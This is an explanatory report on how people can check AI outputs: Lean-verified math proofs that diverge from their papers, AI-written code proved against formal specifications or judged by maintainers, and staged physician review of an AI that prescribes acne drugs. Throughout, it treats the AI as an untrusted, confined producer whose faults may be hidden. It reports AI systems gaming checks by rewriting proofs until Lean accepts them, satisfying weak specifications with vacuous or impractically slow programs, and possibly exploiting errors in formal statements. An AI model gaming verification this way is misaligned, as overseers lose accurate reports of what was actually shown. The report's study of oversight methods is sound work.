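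Sometimes even an expert can't tell at a glance what a file proves. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes a few lines, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 other lines. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines and include the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. They are a small part of what Axiom's system wrote, and nobody has to read the proof itself. But at a minute a line, reading the definitions would take somebody who knows both Lean and group theory about 93 hours, or more than two working weeks.

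The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is even harder to state formally. A proposed formal version relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Mathlib. Its definitions lack the support that a successful proof gives Axiom's, because the conjecture is still open. If an AI system proves the formal version, mathematicians will have to check whether it has solved the problem or exploited an error in those lines.

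### When Lean checks a different proof from the one in the paper

A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was sound.

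This is because AI systems usually formalize a proof by writing a Lean version and revising it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process checks whether the Lean version still follows the written argument. If the written proof is wrong, Lean will accept only a version that departs from it.

A much larger example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof that solutions of these equations can blow up. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), AI agents spent 88 hours on the problem and another 17 on the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code and found two discrepancies.

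One is in a lemma about an operator N, which measures how fast a function F changes in a fixed direction. The lemma is about reversing N, and it limits how large the derivatives of the result can be. If ‖F‖ᵣ stands for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, the two versions are

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper requires control of four more derivatives of F and the Lean version requires five. The Lean version assumes more, so it is the weaker of the two.

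The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves and bound the contribution of each. A wave of frequency k contributes at most about 1/k³ in the paper and 1/k⁴ in the Lean proof. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/k² and 1/k³, which are both finite. The paper's stronger bound may therefore be correct, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

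The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof uses another method, and its bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, so the paper's bound doesn't follow from the Lean one.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other because Lean has not checked it. This matters most to people who want to use parts of the paper, such as the four-derivative bound, in other problems. They would be relying on a long and difficult manuscript, whereas anyone citing the blow-up can rely on Lean's kernel.

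Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they show to be harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem that no procedure can recognise every harmful program, this rules out a method that always works but implies little about any particular paper. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra each of the two passages and said they suspected a mistranslation, it found the mismatch in just over three minutes. Checking its findings by hand took far longer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a group of mathematicians who worked similarly, using Claude and ChatGPT mostly to decipher what the OpenAI paper stated and then checking the answers against the paper and the Lean code.

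Formalizing a written proof can expose a gap in it if someone follows the argument closely. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes one case. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had sent a journal a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for the mistake that such proofs almost always contain, and suggested formalizing the proof in Lean with the help of AI. Fukui spent months doing so. The last step required stating separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and Fukui then saw that the manuscript never proved it. An AI system instructed only to get the theorem past Lean would have looked for another proof. Whether or not it found one, it might never have told Fukui where the original argument failed.

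### How much checking people can do

The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, offers a simple formula for what happens when output grows faster than the supply of people who can judge it. The share that gets checked is

min(1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG))

where G is the number of outputs, m the share of the checking that machines can do, κ the expert hours that the rest requires for each output, and V the expert hours available. The "min" keeps the answer from exceeding 100%.

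Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines can do 40% of the checking, that each of the 722 papers also needs 20 expert hours, and that mathematicians can spare 1,000 hours. The papers need 722 × 20 = 14,440 expert hours, so mathematicians can cover about 7% of the remaining 60%. The total share checked is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.07, or about 44%.

This figure sounds better than it is. The machines account for 40 of the 44 points, and 1,000 hours is enough for people to do their part for only 50 papers. If that part includes making sure that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, nobody has done so for the other 672. The table shows how both figures respond when the assumptions change:

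| Case | Overall share checked | Papers for which experts finish their part |
|---|---|---|
| 722 papers, 40% by machine, 20 hours each, 1,000 hours available | 44% | 50 |
| Twice the expert hours | 48% | 100 |
| 5 hours a paper instead of 20 | 57% | 200 |
| 80% by machine, still 20 hours a paper | 81% | 50 |
| Twice as many papers | 42% | 50 |
| Only 50 papers | 100% | 50 |

Better machine checking raises the overall share the most, but it helps experts finish more papers only if it also reduces the hours they need. Clearer statements and better libraries reduce those hours directly.

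Gan's formula describes capacity and doesn't estimate how many unchecked papers are wrong. It also leaves out how experts choose what to read, which would surely not be at random. 14,440 hours is not an enormous amount of work, since 722 mathematicians could cover it in half a working week each. The harder problem is probably that only a handful of specialists, who have their own work to do, can judge some of these papers.

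Reviewers under pressure may also check everything less thoroughly. Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. The reviews have become shorter since 2022, and the reviewers report less confidence in them. Gan also suggests that there may be fewer capable reviewers in a generation if AI takes over the problems on which students used to practise, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it. Nobody has tested that prediction yet.

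Even with more accurate AI, more errors can get through if the volume of work grows enough. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, for example from 10 in 100 applications to 15 in 300. Naito restricts the analysis to fields where mistakes cause serious harm and no mechanical check can settle what is correct, so it doesn't cover theorems verified in Lean. Wrong lemmas in unread papers do less damage than wrong drug approvals, but they can accumulate in the same way. The same increase would be more worrying for a confined system that designs microbes. If it produced three times as many designs, with half as many dangerous ones per hundred, more dangerous microbes would get past a checker that caught the same share of them.

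Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling a fixed staff delays overload by 2.6 years when the reviewing load rises by 30% a year. Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review. Journals and patent offices would have to impose such a limit on the public, which raises questions of fairness. People who run a confined system can do it much more easily, because they control the output channel. If they had 1,000 hours of expert time and each paper took 20 hours to read, they could let out 50 papers and have experts read them all. OpenAI did not match its output to its readers' time in this way.

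### Whether the release was worth the attention

DeMillo and Lipton regard the release as pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. That process depends on human attention. AI has made proofs almost effortless to produce but hasn't increased the supply of attention, so DeMillo and Lipton think OpenAI has turned mathematicians into unpaid content moderators. Even if every formal statement were right and every checker flawless, they doubt an unreadable proof would be useful, because a student couldn't learn a method from it and apply that method elsewhere.

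Some of their other arguments are weaker, though their complaint about attention doesn't depend on them. They think that anyone who accepts a Lean-checked paper must trust the hidden reasoning of the model that wrote it, but the kernel checks the finished proof however the model arrived at it. They also think the checker nanoda accepted July's false Collatz proof because it shared blind spots with Lean, but Lean's developers found that nanoda had an unrelated bug.

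DeMillo and Lipton also insist that mathematicians have no duty to read any of the papers. But ignoring the papers causes problems too. DeMillo and Lipton cite Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" mathematics by discouraging people from exploring other routes. Papers without a complete formal proof probably discourage people the most. A student considering work on Lech's conjecture needs to know whether it is still open, and the Lean code doesn't settle that. The student must read the manuscript, wait for somebody else to read it, or choose another problem.

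*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), which seven specialists wrote ten days after the release, expresses much of this frustration. They found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release, but also a remarkable disregard for readers. Most of the write-ups were impenetrable, and many differed from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. They warn that a rush to formalize everything could fill libraries with code that nobody uses. Earlier in the year, an AI company had formalized results on packing spheres in higher dimensions while a team of mathematicians was still working on them. The team found it easier to discard the company's code than to clean it up.

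The remedy Avigad and colleagues propose, however, is to formalize more carefully, with AI doing much of the work. Mathematicians had little doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it adds little unless people can build on the code. The written proof of the Navier–Stokes result, by contrast, was mostly incomprehensible, and people came to believe the theorem in large part because Lean had checked it. Avigad and colleagues want a comprehensive library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians can rely on. AI systems would then write formal proofs as they worked, and Lean would reject faulty steps before anyone had to read them.

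Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, published three days before the release, that if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer but wouldn't consider the work finished until he understood why it was true. He expects a flood of correct results to create a lot of work finding and explaining the useful ones, and he wants people to have time and recognition for that work. He would also keep auditing a system with a good record, because it might perform differently after an update or on a new subject.

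This seems a better account of what a Lean-checked theorem is worth than DeMillo and Lipton's claim that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". Volunteers used the Riemann hypothesis to settle Robin's claim about divisors within two days, before anyone could explain why the hypothesis was true. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that the burden should fall on whoever releases the results. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable ones, and send somebody who can explain the result and answer questions. An audience might well notice that a definition is wrong or that a theorem is less interesting than it sounds, but would be much less likely to notice a wrong sign deep in a long calculation, which Lean would catch.

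A company could do both, and this would be reasonable for the results it considers important. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem and then 17 hours formalizing the proof. If mathematicians, like Fukui's reviewer, declined to read long AI-written proofs until they came with Lean code for the main theorem, the mathematicians would save much more time than the producers would lose. This rule would work least well in areas where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions, because the producer would have to write those too, and somebody else would still have to read them.

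## AI-written software: proofs, tests and the maintainer's judgment

A program can do harm as soon as somebody runs it, unlike a wrong theorem, which does little harm until somebody relies on it. The program may delete files, send passwords to a stranger or fail on an input that nobody tried. People who don't trust the system that wrote a program can demand a proof with it, test it, or ask an experienced programmer to read it.

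### A program that arrives with a proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own data. The producer supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the owner's computer derives a formula from the code which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the attached proof proves this formula. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or consult anybody else.

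Suppose a program adds up ten numbers stored in positions 0 to 9. It starts with i = 0 and, as long as i is below 10, reads the number in position i and increases i by 1. The policy requires every read to fall between positions 0 and 9. The proof is that i starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative, and the program reads only when i is below 10. If somebody alters the program so that it continues while i is at most 10, the formula derived from it changes too. It now requires every i up to 10 to be below 10, which is false for 10. The old proof does not prove this new formula, so the computer does not run the program.

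This arrangement would suit the users of a confined system, but they would have to trust the software that derives the formula, since a mistake there would lead the checker to accept a proof of the wrong thing. In one commercial implementation, that software was about 23,000 lines long. Meeting a safety policy also doesn't make a program useful. A program that added up the wrong numbers would pass if it read them from permitted positions.

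### What a sorting program should have to prove

To get a program that is correct as well as safe, people have to specify what it should produce. This is easy to get wrong, even for sorting a list of numbers. The table shows what an unhelpful producer could deliver, with a valid proof, when somebody asks it to sort the list 3, 1, 3.

| What the proof must show about the output | A program that passes |
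|---|---|
| It is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Returns 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and uses only numbers from the input | Returns 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order and contains the same items, each the same number of times | Returns 1, 3, 3 |

An empty list passes the first test because it has no two items in the wrong order. The last requirement prevents this because only one list satisfies it, but it doesn't limit how long the program can take. A program could try every possible ordering of the list until it found the right one, and the proof would still be valid. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years.

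AI systems already leave this kind of gap. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 250 competition problems with specifications in Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used for their container. The agent wrote programs with proofs and could revise each up to 20 times, and Dafny accepted 141 of them. The researchers then ran the 127 accepted programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's tests. Only 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limits on time or memory, so the agent could choose methods that were slow but easy to prove correct. Converting the programs from Dafny to Python also slowed them down.

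A program can also pass verification when very little has been proved about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method for generating Dafny programs and tried it on simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs came with no guarantee about their output. For those programs, Dafny had checked little more than that they would finish running. The researchers' own method requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed tests that the AI had not seen. This can happen when the specification is too weak. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any number that isn't negative. Dafny therefore accepts the program even though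 it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

### How often AI can supply the proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing programs with proofs from formal specifications. It contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which an AI writes a program from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves anything about it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications taken from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software. AI models translated many of them between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust.

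For each task, a model received the specification and had to write the program and the proof. If the checker rejected the result, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in total. A separate script searched for cheating, such as telling the checker to assume a step without proof.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
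|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,300 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | about 2,200 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | about 2,400 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean figures leave out some 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38%. Dafny did best partly because it finds many proof steps automatically. Proofs in Verus must also account for details of real machines, such as numbers that grow too large to store. The tasks differed between the three languages, so the figures show only roughly how the languages compare. *AlgoVeri* avoids this problem by using the same 77 classical algorithms, with the same requirements, in all three.

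Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that AI had translated badly. So although all the proofs were valid, roughly a quarter of them proved something other than what people had intended.

The success rates were out of date within about a year. VeriContest, released in May 2026, is a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems in Rust. Given a specification and a correct program, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable Verus proof at the first attempt for 14% of the problems. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 programs correct. Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could revise its proofs, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't exact. The team also tested Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50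 problems with the longest known proofs, and, working alone, it proved all but one.

The programs required 1,325 theorems. Opus 5.5 took a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 to prove each one, and the whole job cost $1,792. Serbanuta and colleagues later repeated it for about $640 by letting a cheaper model try every theorem first. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

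Lean checked translations of the Rust programs, so people who run the originals also have to trust the translation. The team ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched. The team also had to restate the specifications in a new form. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of these. An AI agent compared most of the rest with the originals, along with a sample of 40 from the other 178, and found no errors. This is decent evidence that the translation is faithful, though a producer that wanted to weaken a specification would have had opportunities to do so.

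Larger software is harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects made up of many connected parts. The agents had to write the missing programs and prove 2,705 specifications in Lean. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90 minutes allowed. Ye and colleagues count only complete projects because any unproved specification could hide a bug. The unfinished work tended to depend on facts about a whole project, which the agent had to discover and prove before it could prove anything else. In a few cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The study dates from August and did not include Opus 5.5 or any GPT-6 model, so its results probably understate what AI can do now.

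### What passing the tests shows

Most software comes with no proof, and programmers rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Testing takes little effort and catches many honest mistakes, but it covers only the inputs somebody chose. Suppose an untrusted system writes a sorting program that drops an item whenever the list begins with one particular 64-bit number. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including a list that begins with that number. A proof that the output contains the same items as the input would rule out the fault.

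Tests can also reject good programs. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for AI programmers, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, with tests that a solution must pass. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Such a test may require a detail that the problem description never mentioned.

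METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the opposite error. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They rejected many for poor style, but also found some that broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

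Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review a baseline of 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, it estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

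The gap looks larger when METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an even chance of completing a task of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counts as success, but only about 8 minutes if a maintainer has to accept the result. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work.

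METR also looked at a few AI changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution in only one of 27 problems. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random. Neither result measures how often tests would miss a fault that a producer had hidden on purpose.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

The AI company Cognition has tried to build the maintainer's judgment into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of whether a maintainer would merge a change into the project. Eric Lu, the first author, also found the factors of RSA-260.

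Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how an early version of the benchmark worked. An agent receives a copy of a real project and a description of one problem, which it works on without help. Its change is then graded using tests the agent cannot see and a list of criteria that a maintainer wrote in advance. The criteria cover whether the change does what it should, breaks anything that used to work, is clean, and follows the project's conventions. A change that solves the problem may therefore fail if nobody else on the project could maintain it.

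On 27 October 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which again judges whether a maintainer would merge a change. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. So one of the strongest public models still fails this standard about half the time. FrontierCode 2.0's tasks are harder than those in METR's study, so the similar figures don't mean models have stopped improving.

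Each task in the first FrontierCode took about 40 hours to prepare. That much work is reasonable for a benchmark, because Cognition can reuse the grading criteria for every new model. It would make little sense for a single change, which a maintainer could read in far less time. So someone who wants one program from a confined system will usually have to rely on people reading the code.

METR's figures give some idea of how reliable such reading is. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. If all of those changes were good, 32% is an estimate of f in the earlier model, the share of good outputs that a checker wrongly rejects. The loss in practice would be smaller, because the maintainers thought these changes were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable, and an author could have fixed most of them.

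When the producer is dangerous, d, the share of harmful outputs that the checker catches, matters more. METR could not measure d because it had planted no faults and nobody knew how many the changes already contained. METR also asked its reviewers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. It did not publish those two figures, which would show directly whether checking takes less time than producing.

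Unlike a test, a reviewer can send back code they can't follow and ask for something simpler, which takes only time. This doesn't protect against code that the reviewer wrongly believes they have understood. The changes in METR's study were small, and the human-written ones altered about 17 lines on average. A hidden fault would surely be easier to miss in a program of several thousand lines, even if AI critics helped the reviewer look for it.

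### Is the specification as hard to write as the program?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that formal proof saves much work. Suppose a customer hires a contractor to build one part of an app and gets back a large amount of code. The customer could in principle demand a proof that the code does what it should and has no security holes. But Wentworth argues that stating in a formal language what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that customers often don't know exactly what they want. He also expects a good security expert to distrust the proof's assumptions.

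VeriContest supports him on the difficulty. Given ordinary descriptions of the problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92% of them but acceptable specifications for only 48%. A specification has to accept every correct result and reject wrong ones, so a small omission can make it wrong. Breen and colleagues had AI systems review their 250 specifications and had to correct 14 of them.

Some specifications also repeat much of the program. One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a number, so that 123 becomes 321, and to return 0 if the result is too large to store in 32 bits. The specification defines the right answer using a second procedure that reverses the digits. This procedure is simpler than the program because it can use numbers of any size, but anyone who can write it could probably write the program too.

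Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a simple model of why this work doesn't disappear as AI improves. It treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which the AI cannot guess because they depend on what the person wants. In one example, with invented numbers, the AI cannot guess 10% of the decisions. A task with 1,000 decisions then takes a person 100 units of effort to specify, 50 to check and about 230 to correct the AI's mistakes. If a proof checker did all the checking, and the AI kept revising until its proof passed, the total would fall from about 380 units to the 100 needed for specification. That remaining effort would still grow with the task, reaching 200 units for a task twice as large.

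This would save a lot of effort, so Wentworth's objection is weaker than it sounds if checking and correcting take up most of the work. But Liang assumes that people can communicate each decision with a fixed amount of effort, and doing so in a formal language may well take much more.

Some specifications take almost no work to write because they are the same for every program. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used such specifications, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the work, explains that software converted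 these tests into specifications automatically. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, whereas the original tests had tried only some of those inputs.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read (see also Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs also apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, as in Necula's scheme, so people don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

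This answers part of Wentworth's point about security holes, since attackers often get in through errors in handling memory. But a library could handle every input without crashing and still accept a forged password. To check for that, somebody has to specify who should get in.

An existing program can also serve as the specification for a better one. Fonseca mentions in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic used its AI to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and then to prove that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Nobody had to describe multiplication in a formal language, but the new version will reproduce any mistake that remains in the old one.

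Engineers who have no old program to compare against can write a simple one. Amazon did something like this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its engineers wrote a simplified version of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. They then ran this version and the real one, which is written in Rust, on many random requests and compared the answers. The proofs cover only the simplified version, so the evidence that the software customers use behaves the same way comes only from tests.

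Cedar partly fits Wentworth's description, because Amazon's engineers in effect wrote the core of the program twice. The facts they proved were much shorter, though, and a mistake in software that controls access could affect many applications at once. *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) quotes the Cedar team calling Lean "a great tool for verified software development", but gives no figures for the work involved. Cedar is therefore evidence that a specification can be worth writing, but not that writing one takes little work.

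De Moura's other examples suggest that proofs let engineers change code with less risk of introducing bugs. SampCert, another Amazon project, adds carefully chosen random noise to data so that nobody can identify the individuals in it. The verified version runs twice as fast as the previous one because its author could try aggressive optimizations and rely on Lean to reject any that introduced a bug. At Microsoft, engineers keep changing their cryptographic software to suit new hardware. After each change, a tool produces a new Lean version of the code and reruns the proofs. The engineers can reuse the same specification many times, which makes the effort of writing it easier to justify.

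Smaller pieces of work need smaller specifications. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) takes 500 problems that programmers have already solved in real projects and pairs each with a formal description of the behaviour its solution requires. Someone who wants a bug fixed can specify the correct behaviour for that bug without specifying the rest of the program. But such a proof doesn't show that the fix leaves everything else working, and one of the complaints of METR's maintainers was that fixes broke other code.

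Professional software verifiers now say that specifications take up most of their attention. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Opus 5.5 translate a piece of software into Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but gains little confidence from hearing that somebody has "formally verified" a system, because people mean very different things by it.

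Wentworth's objection is strongest for something like a new app, whose owners discover what they want by trying it. They have nothing to prove the program against, so they will have to depend on tests and on people who read the code. The objection is weaker when a simple program would do the job but too slowly. People could write the slow version themselves, then ask a confined system for a fast one with a proof that the two always give the same answer. Writing the slow version would be all the work that Wentworth describes, and they would get a fast program that they might never have managed to write themselves.

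## Staged review in medicine: an AI that prescribes and a drug designed by AI

Nobody can define a good prescription as exactly as they can define a sorted list. A doctor may read a prescription, find nothing wrong with it, and still see the patient react badly. Medicine handles this uncertainty through staged review, in which people try an output on a few patients and extend its use only if the results are good. Nobody has to prove in advance that the output is safe, but the first patients have to accept some risk.

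### An AI with a short list of treatments

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that its AI could issue new prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

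The system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels containing drugs such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Clinicians and regulators could therefore judge every possible answer before the system gave one, as with an oracle restricted to a fixed list. But a drug that is safe for most people may be wrong for a particular patient. Doctors generally avoid tretinoin in pregnancy, for example, so the system also has "hard stops", rules that block a prescription or refer the patient to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists hard stops for minors, people with severe acne, anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and patients with organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs.

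In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state agrees with the company to relax its own rules for 12 months but does not endorse the product. The company may not disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state cannot waive federal law, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review before launch.

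### What 100 and 500 patients can show

The pilot has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two of them independently approve each prescription before a pharmacy receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | They review at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral | None given |

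The state and the company both describe the stages as the table does, but ASCO AI in Oncology reported a single physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. The system advances to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in at least 95% of cases, misses no hard stops and causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing. If a patient suffers a serious adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

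Suppose that none of the first 100 patients gets a dangerous prescription. If the true rate of dangerous prescriptions is p, the chance of 100 safe ones in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 3%. So at the usual 95% confidence, a perfect first stage is compatible with a system that endangers up to three patients in every hundred. After 500 safe prescriptions the limit is about 0.6%. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. The same formula gives the chance that a system with a known fault would get through each stage without anyone seeing it:

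| True rate of dangerous prescriptions | Chance of none in 100 | Chance of none in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% |

The first stage would probably expose a system that is often dangerous, and the second would expose one that is dangerous for one patient in a hundred. Neither is likely to reveal a danger to one patient in a thousand. That would be a poor standard for a drug that can stop the heart, but it may be good enough for acne creams, since most of their side effects are mild and patients can stop using them.

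The 95% requirement measures agreement, and physicians can disagree with a prescription that isn't dangerous. Nolla Health says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would reach 95 out of 100 about 80% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would do so only about 6% of the time, so the requirement distinguishes between them fairly well. But it counts a preference for a different cream the same as a serious mistake, so the rule about hard stops probably protects patients more.

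That rule is hard to test on real patients. If ten pregnant patients use the app during the first two stages and the system stops all ten, the result is still compatible with the system missing up to 26% of pregnant patients. Engineers can remove much of this uncertainty by running thousands of invented patients through the software, and the state says outside auditors will stress-test the rules. But no software test can help with a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

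Physicians loosen their review because reviewing takes time. For 1,000 prescriptions, the first stage requires 2,000 reviews, the second 1,000 and the third about 100. But physicians give up the chance to intervene. From the second stage on, a patient may have used a cream for a week before any physician looks at the prescription. In the third, most prescriptions get no review unless the patient reports a problem. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them dangerous, nine months of sampling would have a 39% chance of missing all nine dangerous prescriptions.

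### How the figures can mislead

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and alike, that the reviewers recognise dangerous prescriptions, and that the system behaves the same way when review loosens.

Utah has already changed the rules of another pilot because its cases were too different to review as one group. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Utah's renewal pilots cover between about 20 and 200 drugs each. With 200 drugs, 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug, and a perfect record on blood-pressure pills would be little evidence of safety with antidepressants.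 The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance. If a group gets through without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

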